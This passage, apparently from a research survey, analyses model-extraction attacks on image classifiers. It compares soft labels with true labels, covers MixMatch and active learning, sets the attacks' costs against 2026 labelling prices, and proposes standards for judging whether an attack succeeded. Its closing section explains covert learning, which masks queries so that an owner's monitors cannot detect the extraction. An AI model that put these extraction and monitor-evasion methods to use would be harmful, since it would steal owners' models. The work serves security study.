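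The paper's text gives gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points for the two networks at 10%, somewhat larger than those in its table. The substitutes did about as well when the attacker had only the victim's top five probabilities instead of all 1,000.

The best copy also learned from the unlabelled photographs by predicting whether each had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no human labels. Adding this rotation loss to a model trained on ImageNet's labels raised its accuracy from 61.2% to 62.5%. With the victim's labels and the same rotation loss, accuracy reached 64.5%. Of the total gain of 3.3 points, 1.3 came from the rotation loss and 2 from the victim's labels.

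The second premise is therefore false for this victim. Its answers were more useful than true labels, even to an attacker who already had true labels for every photograph. But the experiment doesn't show why. The victim may have learned things from the billion private pictures that ImageNet's labels don't contain. Or soft labels may be better to learn from, whichever model provides them. Separating the two explanations would require a second victim trained only on ImageNet.

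### Soft labels from a teacher without private data

Research on distillation can partly substitute for that missing comparison. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on a public dataset and then trained pairs of students on part of it. The two students in each pair had the same design and settings, but one learned from true labels and the other from the teacher's soft labels.

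| Student's share of the data | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-100, true labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56.92% | 61.66% | 12.44% | 22.21% |
| 10% | 74.20% | 80.21% | 35.36% | 60.82% |
| 20% | 78.82% | 83.62% | 53.21% | 69.93% |
| 40% | 82.35% | 85.61% | 65.66% | 74.41% |
| 100% | 85.43% | 86.96% | 74.42% | 76.54% |

On both datasets, a student trained on soft labels for 40% of the photographs was about as accurate as one trained on true labels for all of them. The largest gain on ImageNet, about 15 points, came from a teacher that had no private pictures. That is far more than the billion-image victim added. The networks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but that victim's labels may have been useful for reasons other than its private pictures.

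Lanzillotta and colleagues tested whether any softened label would give the same benefit as the teacher's. They used label smoothing, which takes the true labels and spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes. This changed accuracy by less than one point in every case, so the benefit came from the particular probabilities the teacher assigned. When they kept only the teacher's top class, the gains shrank, especially for students with little data.

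These results seem to contradict those of Shafran and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10 and found hardly any difference between soft and true labels. Temperature may explain part of the disagreement, since Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset and low temperatures reduced the gains. Attackers can tune temperature too, so the three-way comparison may understate what a skilled attacker could get from the same answers.

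The gains were greatest when the student had much less data than the teacher, as an attacker usually does. When the student had more data than the teacher, true labels worked better, because a student that copies the teacher ends up only slightly more accurate than the teacher.

### When the victim is only a labelling oracle

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) explain in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* why soft labels can speed up learning without leading to a better model. Suppose nine in ten pictures with a certain kind of blur show cats and the rest show dogs. The true label for each picture is either "cat" or "dog", so the student needs many examples to learn the proportion. A good teacher gives the student that proportion with every such picture by answering "cat 0.9".

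They prove this for generalised linear models, a family of simple models that includes logistic regression. The student sees a part $v$ of each input $x$ and adjusts its weights after each example. Let $C$ measure the random variation in these adjustments with true labels, and $C'$ the variation with the teacher's. If the teacher gives the correct probabilities, then

$$C - C' \succeq \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)\,v v^{\top}\right]$$

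The symbol $\succeq$ means "at least as large in every direction", and $\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)$ is how much the true label varies among identical inputs. For the blurry pictures, this variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 999 in 1,000 of them showed cats, it would be about 0.001, and the teacher would have almost no noise to remove. The student eventually reaches the same weights with either kind of label.

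CIFAR-10 photographs mostly have one obvious label, so this theory predicts little benefit from the victim's answers, which is what Shafran and colleagues found. It doesn't explain the large gains that Lanzillotta and colleagues measured on the same photographs. The difference is probably due to what the teacher had learned. The theory assumes that the student either has an unlimited supply of fresh examples or shares a fixed dataset with the teacher. In the experiments with the largest gains, the teacher had trained on up to fifty times as many labelled photographs as the student, and its probabilities gave the student some of what it had learned from the extra photographs.

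Soft labels can carry information about examples missing from the student's training data. The student that Hinton and colleagues trained without any images of the digit 3 could still recognise most 3s after a small correction. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that soft labels can leak the teacher's knowledge of held-out data.

The second premise therefore needs a condition. A victim is only a labelling oracle if its answers contain no more useful information about the task than the labels the attacker could otherwise get. An attacker who has true labels for most of the victim's training set meets or nearly meets this condition. An attacker who has true labels for 2% of that set doesn't, and neither does an attacker whose victim learned from a much larger private dataset.

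Instead of querying a victim, an attacker can also train their own teacher on the labels they already have. At 100% of the data in the table above, the teacher had trained on the same labels as the students, and its soft labels still added 1.53 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.12 on CIFAR-100. Anyone with those labels could get the same benefit without a victim. The gains of about half a point that Jagielski and colleagues measured on the whole of ImageNet are small enough that the attacker's own teacher might have matched them.

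Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) for language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Given enough data or computing power, students that learned from a teacher did no better than models trained directly on text. With less, distillation was more efficient, provided that a teacher already existed or would have other uses. If someone had to train a teacher for a single student, it was better to train the student directly. Attackers don't have to train a teacher, because the victim's owner has already done so. Beyond a certain point, though, the student got worse as the teacher improved.

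A teacher's labels can beat true labels without containing extra knowledge. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) worked out which teacher would give the lowest error to a linear regression student with fewer examples than input variables. Compared with the true relationship, the best teacher exaggerated the strongest patterns in the data and played down the weakest, which the student had too few examples to learn reliably. This lowered the student's error at a given number of examples, but did not make the error fall faster as examples were added. The best distortion depends on how much data the student has, so a victim trained for other customers would match it only by chance.

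A victim's answers can also be worse than ordinary labels. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses teachers that miss part of the task. A student of such a teacher keeps getting closer to it, which improves fidelity, but the student's accuracy on the real task stops improving.

An attacker can't choose between true labels and the victim's labels from the victim's accuracy alone. Lanzillotta and colleagues took teachers pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and retrained only their last layer for new tasks. For recognising cars, with 8,144 training pictures, the teacher's accuracy was just 55.03%, yet a student trained on its soft labels reached 73.84%, compared with 70.20% for one trained on true labels. For recognising food, with 75,750 pictures, the teacher reached 70.76%, and a student trained on its soft labels reached 75.09%, compared with 81.84% for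 one trained on true labels. The weak car teacher's labels still added something to a small dataset, while the food teacher's labels lowered the accuracy of a student that had enough data to do better without them.

### How 250 labels can be enough

Some attacks seem to get far more from each of the victim's answers than a label could provide. For example, the CIFAR-10 attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 answers to produce a good copy when it used MixMatch. Whether the victim's answers explain this result depends on how well MixMatch performs with 250 true labels.

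*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed for semi-supervised learning, in which a network learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled photograph, the method makes two altered copies, for example by flipping or cropping it, and averages the network's predictions for them. It then sharpens the average by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, and uses the result as the guessed label. For example, an average of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog becomes about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

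Next, the method blends pairs of photographs and blends their labels in the same proportions. A mixture of 80% cat picture and 20% truck picture gets the label "cat 0.8, truck 0.2". The network trains on these blends, and its guesses improve as it does. It learns what the classes are from the labelled photographs, and much of the rest of what it learns comes from the unlabelled ones.

The two papers tested the same numbers of labels on the same datasets, so their results can stand side by side:

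| Dataset and number of labels | Victim's answers, ordinary training | Victim's answers, MixMatch | True labels, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 88.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 93.76% |
| SVHN, 250 | 79.25% | 95.82% | 96.22% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 89.47% | 96.87% | 96.73% |
| SVHN, 4,000 | 94.25% | 97.07% | 97.11% |

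True labels did slightly better in five of the six cases. These small differences mean little, because the experiments were separate and results with so few labels vary with the choice of photographs (the standard deviation was 0.87 points for 250 true labels on CIFAR-10). MixMatch made a much larger difference, beating ordinary training by almost 35 points with 250 answers on CIFAR-10. The method and the unlabelled photographs, not the victim, reduced the number of answers needed.

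Changing only the method has similarly large effects. With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, the next-best method that Berthelot and colleagues tested had an error rate of 36.03%, more than three times that of MixMatch. Removing only the blending step from MixMatch raised its error from 11.80% to 39.11%. Later in 2019, *RealMix* reported an error of 9.79% (90.21% accuracy) with 250 true labels, better than the attack had achieved with 250 of the victim's answers.

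This evidence supports two claims about the victim as a labelling oracle, that an attacker needs suitable inputs and that labels are available elsewhere. An attacker with 50,000 suitable photographs could label 250 of them by hand. The real number of labels needed is higher, since Berthelot and colleagues used 5,000 labelled examples to choose the method's settings. Unlabelled photographs can also help more than a large number of labels. MixMatch reached 97.78% accuracy with about 604,000 photographs of house numbers and only 250 labels, while ordinary training on 73,257 photographs, all with true labels, reached 97.41%.

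### Choosing which inputs to label

Active learning saves labels differently, by choosing the most useful inputs to label. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, observed that an attacker and an active learner have almost the same task. Both send inputs to an oracle to be labelled and try to learn its rule with as few queries as possible.

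Choosing which inputs to ask about can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner needs. Suppose the victim takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "no" below some cut-off and "yes" above it. A learner who gets answers for randomly chosen numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. A learner who can choose the numbers starts with 0.5, moves to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. Ten questions are enough, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. For classifiers that divide inputs with a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the number of random examples needed grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. With well-chosen questions, and under certain assumptions about the data, it grows only as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

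Chandrasekaran and colleagues make the connection formal. In their definition, an attack on a known family of models succeeds with $q$ queries if, for every victim in the family,

$$\Pr\left[\,\text{Err}(g) \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $g$ is the substitute, $\text{Err}(g)$ measures how far it is from the victim, and $\gamma$ is the required probability of success. Any active learning method that reaches error $\varepsilon$ with $q$ questions, and with at least that probability, is therefore an extraction attack, because the attacker can run it unchanged and send its questions to the victim. This definition measures only how close the copy is to the victim, not whether it is accurate or was worth the cost.

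The result applies to query synthesis, a kind of active learning in which the learner can construct any input. Other kinds of active learning choose from real examples, either from a fixed collection or as they arrive one at a time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues preferred query synthesis because it requires no assumptions about the attacker's data. Their methods worked well on simple models, including kernel support vector machines, for which they needed between 5 and 224 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

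The savings are much smaller for deep image networks. Shafran and colleagues cite improvements of up to 7% on CIFAR-10 when the learner has labels for 5% of the dataset, and up to 5% when it has labels for 10%. In Oliynyk and colleagues' attacks with synthetic pictures, active learning changed the ResNet-18 substitute's accuracy by between −2.11 and +4.93 points. It helped in every case with 10,000 or 20,000 queries, but had mixed effects with 1,000 or 5,000. The team suspects that a substitute with so little training is a poor guide to which pictures to query next.

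Shafran and colleagues use the connection in the opposite direction. If attackers could copy complex models with a few thousand queries, the same methods should let anyone train such models with a few thousand human labels. Active learning hasn't reduced the number of labels needed by that much, so they conclude that the attackers' success came mostly from the data they started with. Their conclusion fits the MixMatch results, where the improvement came from the unlabelled photographs, but it fits less well with one of their own examples, the small neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied with about 1,000 queries. That attack solved equations using the victim's exact probabilities, which human annotators can't provide.

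Query synthesis has a similar limitation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that invented inputs can be awkward for people to label, whereas a model will answer any of them. An attacker who depends on such queries therefore can't simply replace the victim with human annotators, but one who already has suitable photographs gains little from synthetic queries. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and the victim's answers to random pixels, the attacker in Shafran and colleagues' experiments reached only 82.56%, whereas MixMatch reached 93.76% with unlabelled real photographs, 4,000 true labels and no victim.

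## When stealing is cheaper than training

Even an attacker who could train a model without querying the victim needs labels from somewhere, and human annotators usually charge more per image than a web service does. Since an attack makes sense for a thief only if it saves money, Shafran and colleagues suggest an economic test for attacks that aim at accuracy, in which the copy must do the task nearly as well as the victim and cost less than developing the victim.

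They divide the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling data and training, and put the first two into an inequality:

$$n(p + c) > n_a(p_a + c_a)$$

The left side is the owner's total cost, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $p$ the price of a label and $c$ the cost of collecting an example. The right side is the attacker's total cost, where $n_a$ is the number of queries, $p_a$ the price of a query and $c_a$ the cost of finding or making an input. The attack is cheaper if the left side is larger.

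Cheap labels from the victim model save an attacker little when both the attacker and the owner have to pay for expensive inputs. Suppose each picture costs $1 to collect, a human label costs $0.04 and a query costs $0.001. An attacker who needs as many pictures as the owner then spends 96% of what the owner spent.

### The CIFAR-10 case

For CIFAR-10, Shafran and colleagues treat collection as free, since anyone can gather pictures of cats and trucks from the internet. The dataset's 60,000 images cost $2,400 to label at Amazon's rate of $0.04 a label, and $2,000 at Google's rates. An attacker breaks even when the price per query equals the owner's $2,400 divided by the number of queries. A data-free attack that needs 20 million queries breaks even at $0.00012 a query, while one that needs only 3,000 suitable photographs breaks even at $0.80.

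The text mistakenly attributes the $2,400 in the calculation to Google. With Google's actual total, the two prices would be $0.00010 and $0.67, which changes nothing important.

A more serious problem is the assumption that 3,000 photographs are enough. In the same paper's experiments, even 5,000 produced a copy with only 79.21% accuracy. That fails the accuracy condition, so the copy's break-even price is meaningless. With 25,000 photographs, the copy came within four points of the victim's accuracy, but the break-even price falls to about $0.10.

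Real services charge far less than that. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists image labelling at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month, with the rate falling in steps to $0.00025. Rekognition isn't a CIFAR-10 classifier, but its pricing suggests what a victim might charge. At $0.001 each, 25,000 queries cost $25, about 1% of the owner's labelling bill. The attack therefore still passes the cost test with more than eight times as many queries as Shafran and colleagues assumed. New customers also get up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 queries.

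The data-free attack saves no money at the same rates. Sending 20 million queries in one month would cost $13,200, more than five times the owner's bill, and even the lowest rate is twice the break-even price.

### Costs outside the inequality

Labelling can be a very small part of what a model costs. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models inside mobile apps, estimates what a thief would save by stealing a model trained on 750,000 images: $9,000 for labelling, $38,040 for storage and training, and $725,000 for a year's work by five engineers. Labelling is about 1% of the total.

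That estimate fits a thief who takes the finished model file from a phone. A thief who queries a service has to train a substitute, which also takes engineers. Some of their training runs will fail, but they may skip much of the owner's search for a good design, because they can start from a published network and already know that the task is possible.

Stealing a model can take less computing time than training one, or more. In *MEAOD* (2023), an attack on object detectors, the substitutes trained in about 27 to 28 hours, while the victims took 80 to 126 hours on the same two graphics cards, even though the attacker's dataset was larger (93,690 images against 60,655). *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite for a traffic-sign classifier, where extraction and training together took about 9.5 times as long as training from scratch with labelled data.

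For small classifiers, neither result involves much money. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* lists a machine with one graphics processor at $0.7364 an hour, so a day costs less than $18. The wait may be a bigger problem, because 20 million queries at ten a second take 23 days, during which the owner may notice.

Stealing a model also carries legal risk. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current legislation protects machine learning models as trade secrets, and that owners lose this protection once a model leaks. That potential loss gives owners a reason to sue. An attacker who compares stealing with paying annotators for labels should therefore add the cost of getting caught, multiplied by the chance of it happening, to the cost of stealing.

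### The attacker's alternative

What the owner spent is also a poor benchmark for the attacker's decision. The attacker can't get that money back or avoid spending it. They can only choose between querying the victim and obtaining an equally good model some other way. Let $B$ be the cost of the cheapest other way, $T_a$ the attacker's spending on training and engineers, and $R$ the expected legal cost. The attack then pays if

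$$n_a(p_a + c_a) + T_a + R < B$$

The owner's costs don't appear in this version at all.

This can change whether stealing is cheaper. Suppose for now that 3,000 labels are enough for the attacker with 3,000 photographs. If the victim charges $0.10 a query, the attack costs $300, far less than the owner's $2,400. But annotators would label the same photographs for $120. True labels train about as good a model as the victim's answers in this setting, and the photographs cost the same either way, so the attacker has wasted $180. The break-even price is $0.04 a query, not $0.80, however much the owner spent.

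At Rekognition's prices the attack is again cheaper, but not by much. The MixMatch attacker needs 4,000 labels, which cost $4 from the victim and $160 from annotators. The attack therefore saves $156, although it seems to save $2,396 when compared with the owner's bill. At the salaries assumed in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, $156 pays for a little over two hours of one engineer's time. If writing the query program and avoiding detection takes a morning longer than setting up a labelling job, the attack costs more than paying annotators.

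Shafran and colleagues suggest that crowdsourced labels may be a cost-effective alternative to the victim for many tasks, including the usual benchmarks. The stronger argument for this is that a good training method needs so few labels that even a large difference in price per label adds little to the total cost. On the price of a label alone, the suggestion seems wrong, because a company that sells an easy classification task can hardly charge more than a person would, and Rekognition charges one fortieth as much.

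Comparing an attack's cost with what the owner spent can also understate the attack's value. A hospital that trains a model on diagnoses from its own records may pay almost nothing for labels. Suppose it spent $2,000 in total, an attack on its model costs $5,000, and an outsider would need $50,000 to assemble similar records. The attack fails under the original inequality, but it saves the attacker $45,000.

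At the other extreme, someone may already have published a model that does the task. $B$ is then close to zero, and no attack can cost less.

### What a label costs in 2026

Shafran and colleagues took their prices from services that have since closed, either entirely or to new customers. Google Cloud shut down its labelling service on January 31, 2025. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Ground Truth, its equivalent, on July 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) gives September 30 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Amazon's customers hired people for small tasks at a few cents each.

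Simple human labels still cost only a few cents each. An academic group paid about $0.03 per label to have short texts sorted into three categories, according to WS-DL's *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025). The group also tried using three workers per text and taking the majority label, which would raise the price to about $0.09. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* lists a fee of $0.03 per image for human review, and one of its examples adds $0.012 per reviewer, so an image with three reviewers costs $0.066. PixlData, a small annotation company, lists $0.06 per image plus $0.025 per annotation for large orders. A label checked by several people therefore costs more than the $0.04 in the CIFAR-10 case, perhaps twice as much.

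General-purpose AI models are much cheaper. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whether the input is text or images, and $2.50 per million output tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* counts 1,290 tokens for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If that count also applies to Flash-Lite, and the instructions take another 100 tokens and the answer 10, then one label costs

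$$\frac{1{,}390 \times \$0.30 + 10 \times \$2.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.00044$$

| Source of labels | Price per image | 4,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human reviewers, Augmented AI | $0.066 | $264 | $3,960 |
| Annotators, as priced by Shafran and colleagues | $0.04 | $160 | $2,400 |
| Specialised classifier, at Rekognition's price | $0.001 | $4 | $60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | about $0.00044 | about $1.80 | about $27 |

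Google also bills for any reasoning the model does before it answers. Five hundred reasoning tokens per picture would nearly quadruple the price and make the specialised classifier cheaper. With or without reasoning, the two prices differ by a few dollars.

The price gap between human and model labels is wider for text. OpenAI lists gpt-6-luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Labelling a short text might take 500 input tokens, including instructions, and 10 output tokens. That would cost $0.000055, less than 1/500 of what the academic group paid for one worker's label. Prices are also falling quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the input price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), and gpt-6-luna's input price is half that.

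An attacker who wants labels for everyday pictures or simple texts now has little reason to query a specialised victim. A general-purpose model costs about as little to query and can label examples with any set of classes the attacker describes. The victim is the better choice only if its labels are more accurate, which the attacker can check by comparing both models' labels with human labels on a few hundred examples.

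Some of the risk remains, because the general-purpose model now serves as the labelling oracle and its owner may object too. An attacker can avoid that by running an open model on a rented machine, if the model's licence allows this use. Hiring people doesn't guarantee human labels. The Next Web cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete their tasks.

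### Labels that need a specialist

Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medicine. Raj, Swaika and colleagues attacked a gallbladder cancer classifier in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, and their attack makes it possible to test that exception. The victim sorts ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant. Its developers had trained it on 1,255 labelled images from 218 patients. The attacker used 15,800 frames from a public collection of ultrasound videos and sent 5,000 queries, and the victim returned only hard labels.

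The attacker thus needed about four times as many answers as the owner had labelled images. If the video frames cost nothing, the original inequality becomes

$$1{,}255\,(p + c) > 5{,}000\,p_a$$

and the attack pays as long as a query costs less than a quarter of what the owner spent on each labelled scan. Raj and colleagues call medical labelling expensive but give no figure, and PixlData quotes prices for medical annotation only on request. The result hardly depends on the exact figure. At Rekognition's price the queries would cost $5. If the service charged a full dollar per scan, the attack would still cost less than the owner's data provided that each labelled scan had cost more than about $4, and that sum has to cover both obtaining the scan and paying a specialist to read it.

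The copy has more trouble with the accuracy condition. These are the results for the best one, alongside the victim and two radiologists whose scores come from an earlier study:

| | Accuracy | Malignant cases detected | Non-malignant cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% |
| Best copy | 77.05% | 90.00% | 76.00% |
| Radiologist A | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% |
| Radiologist B | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% |

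Raj and colleagues emphasise that the copy was more accurate than the radiologists. But it was 13 points less accurate than the victim, and it raised false alarms on 24% of the non-malignant cases, compared with the victim's 10%. Whether the copy works "nearly as well" depends on how the buyer uses it. A clinic that uses it only to decide who needs a second examination might accept the false alarms, because the copy missed few cancers.

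The radiologists' scores matter more for the comparison with the attacker's alternative. On photographs of cats and trucks, a person's label is usually right, so annotators can replace the victim. Here, two specialists agreed with the dataset's labels only about 70% of the time, so those labels presumably rest on more than a look at the image. An attacker who paid radiologists to label the video frames would probably get worse labels than the victim's, at a much higher price. (The victim's 90.16% applies to images like its own training data, and it may do worse on frames from other videos.)

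Two other alternatives were cheaper still. The first was to download the victim model, which its developers had published, though this wouldn't work against a commercial service that keeps its model secret. The second was to train on the video collection's own labels, which mark each video as malignant or non-malignant. Raj and colleagues deliberately left these unused. The labels can't separate normal from benign cases, but a classifier trained on them would have shown how much of the copy's ability to detect cancer came from the victim.

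A general-purpose model could label all 15,800 frames for about $7 at the Flash-Lite price. An attacker would then have no financial reason to query the gallbladder classifier unless its labels were more accurate. Raj and colleagues did not compare the two models' accuracy.

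## Stating a complete test of success

The scores of the gallbladder classifier's copy can't settle whether that attack succeeded, because there is no comparable model trained without the victim. A complete claim of success has to state six things:

- the measure, such as task accuracy or fidelity
- the test distribution
- the threshold that the copy must reach
- the budgets for queries and data
- the attacker's prior knowledge, including pretrained weights and picture generators
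- the no-victim baseline, which is the best model the attacker could have trained with the same data and money without querying the victim

Let $M(g)$ be the copy's score on the chosen measure and test distribution, and $M(g_0)$ the baseline's. An attack that stays within its budgets then succeeds if

$$M(g) \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad M(g) - M(g_0) \ge \Delta$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $\Delta$ is the smallest improvement that would make querying the victim worthwhile. The left-hand condition tests whether the copy is good enough for the attacker's purpose, and the right-hand one whether the victim's answers made it so. Prices matter too, because the baseline has the same money to spend. If human labels cost forty times as much as queries, it gets one fortieth as many.

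### Two definitions in use

Shafran and colleagues require a copy to do the task nearly as well as the victim and to cost less than developing the victim. Zhao and colleagues define a $(t, q)$-model extraction attack in terms of fidelity. The attacker can only query the victim, and succeeds if, after at most $q$ queries, the copy agrees with the victim on at least a share $t$ of a validation set.

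| Part of the claim | Shafran and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
| Test distribution | The victim's task | A validation set |
| Threshold | "Nearly as well" as the victim | $t$ |
| Query budget | Part of the cost | $q$ |
| Data and prior knowledge | Data are part of the cost | Not included |
| Comparison | Cost of developing the victim | None |

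The $(t, q)$ definition is easier to check, but it leaves out the attacker's data and prior knowledge, which can decide the result. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had all of a CIFAR-10 victim's training photographs, without labels, and could send 1,000 queries. Querying randomly chosen photographs gave a fidelity of 35.38%. In a second attack, the attacker first trained the substitute on the unlabelled photographs with MoCo, a method that teaches a network to match altered versions of the same picture. The attacker then queried the photographs on which the substitute's predictions were least certain, and fidelity reached 71.75%. If $t$ is 70%, only the second attack succeeds, although both used the same victim, photographs and number of queries.

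Even this comparison depends on how well the experimenters trained the weaker attacker. Jagielski and colleagues trained a plain substitute on 1,000 answers, without MoCo, and it reached 73.47% task accuracy. Their victim had 95.75%, so the substitute's fidelity must have been at least 69.2%. The victims and networks were different, but much of the 36-point gain may be due to poor training of the weaker attacker. A no-victim baseline needs the same care, because a badly trained one makes the victim's contribution look larger than it is.

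A threshold also can't carry over from one task to another. With 4,000 queries, Zhao and colleagues reached 47.21% fidelity against a service that sorts traffic signs into 43 classes. That is about twenty times the agreement expected from uniform guessing, but on a two-class task it would be below the 50% expected from guessing.

They reached 95.1% fidelity against Clarifai's two-class filter with about 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. For the attack, they had gathered 5,000 pictures from public sources, 2,500 for each class. An attacker who collects pictures by class already has a rough label for each, so a model trained on those labels would be a natural baseline.

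Unlike these two definitions, the one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues accounts for luck, because it requires the attack to work with at least a stated probability. In an experiment, this means repeating the attack with different random starting weights and data samples, and reporting how often it reaches the threshold.

### What published attacks report

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues, shows how rarely researchers state all of this. Only a small share of the 47 image-classifier papers it covers explicitly set out what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The reviewers had to infer most of these threat models from the experiments, and some papers described one attacker but tested another. No single measure of success appears in all 47 papers.

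The reviewers sorted attacks by the attacker's knowledge to find out which ones they could fairly compare. They distinguished four kinds of data, three kinds of output (hard labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients), and whether the substitute had the victim's architecture, which gives 24 scenarios. In the largest, which contains at most 11 papers, the attacker has unrelated pictures, sees only hard labels and uses a different architecture from the victim's. A quarter of the scenarios contain no papers, and more than half contain three or fewer.

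Even attacks in the same scenario may not be comparable, because the scheme leaves out pretrained weights. The reviewers consider these part of the attacker's knowledge, but too few papers report them. Twenty-nine of the 47 don't make clear whether the substitute started from random or pretrained weights. The "data-free" group also mixes attackers with very different resources, because it includes anyone who trains the substitute without real pictures, even if the generator that made the synthetic ones had learned from real photographs.

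Query counts are also hard to interpret because a paper usually reports the largest number of queries it used, which may be more than the attack needed. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of the victim's training set. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100.

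Their recommendations cover most of a complete claim:

- Before the experiment, researchers should state the attacker's data, the outputs the attacker sees, both architectures, any pretrained models and the query budget. They should check whether the attacker's pictures overlap with the victim's training or test data. If the attacker uses the victim to label a validation set, those queries should count towards the budget.
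- When they report results, they should give both accuracy and fidelity, together with the victim's own accuracy. They should leave a standard test set unchanged, and remove each new component of the attack in turn to see what it contributes.
- They should also test attacks against real services and current defences, publish failures, and release enough detail for others to repeat the work.

For transferability, they recommend borrowing established tests from research on adversarial examples.

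The reviewers recommend using earlier attacks with the same threat model as baselines. These can show which attack is better, but not whether the attacker needed the victim. If one attack reaches 92% and an older one 90%, the new attack is better, but training on true labels for the same photographs might also give 92%. Researchers could check this with one more test of the kind the review already recommends, keeping the data, network and training method the same but replacing the victim's answers with true labels.

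### Random examples as a baseline

Learning theory gives a formal way to measure part of what an attacker gains from queries. In the standard setting, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives random inputs with their labels and must find a rule that is probably close to the right one. In another setting, the learner chooses the inputs to be labelled. Comparing the two settings shows how much the learner gains by choosing.

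For some rules, choosing the inputs helps a great deal. Suppose a rule takes a string of $n$ bits, counts the ones in certain secret positions, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) explains that if every answer is correct, a learner can find the secret positions from roughly $n$ random examples with ordinary algebra. If some answers are wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to do this from random examples. The assumption that no such way exists is called learning parity with noise, or LPN. The problem becomes easy again if the learner can choose the inputs, because it can send a string with a single 1, repeat it a few times to rule out errors, and find out whether that position is secret.

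Anyone who watches these queries can find the secret positions too. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, studied how a learner could prevent this. One of their examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test molecules but does not want the laboratory to learn what the results reveal. Their definition has two requirements:

- **Completeness:** the learner very probably ends up with a rule almost as good as the best one in the family it is considering.
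- **Privacy:** a program that sees only random examples can produce fake records of queries and answers, and no efficient observer can tell them from real ones.

The observer therefore learns nothing that random examples would not also have taught.

Canetti and Karchmer achieve this by masking each query. Suppose the secret positions are the first and third of four bits, and the learner wants the answer for 1000. The learner has already sent two random strings, 0110 and 1011, and received the answers 1 and 0. The learner adds these strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, to get 1101, then adds 1101 to the real query and sends the result, 0101. The answer is 0. The answer to a sum of strings is the sum of their answers, so the learner adds the earlier answers, 1 and 0, to this one and gets 1, the correct answer for 1000. The real method also flips a few bits at random. Under the LPN assumption,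 an efficient observer who doesn't know which strings went into the mask can't distinguish the masked queries from random ones.

Canetti and Karchmer used variants of this method to build covert learners for noisy parity rules and for moderately sized decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple tests. The results for decision trees need a stronger version of the LPN assumption.

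In model extraction, the learner is the attacker and the observer is software that the owner uses to detect suspicious queries. The attacker therefore gets the model, while the queries reveal no more to the owner's monitor than random examples would. An owner would instead want a defence under which the attacker learns no more from query access than from random labelled examples.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether monitoring can provide this kind of security. A monitor is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. The paper shows that a monitor with both properties would give provable security for models that are hard to learn from random examples. But its main theorem shows that, if the stronger LPN assumption holds, no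 efficient monitor can be sound and meet a basic form of completeness for a broad class of models, those that a moderate-sized decision tree can represent. Covert attacks evade such monitors because their queries look like an honest customer's.

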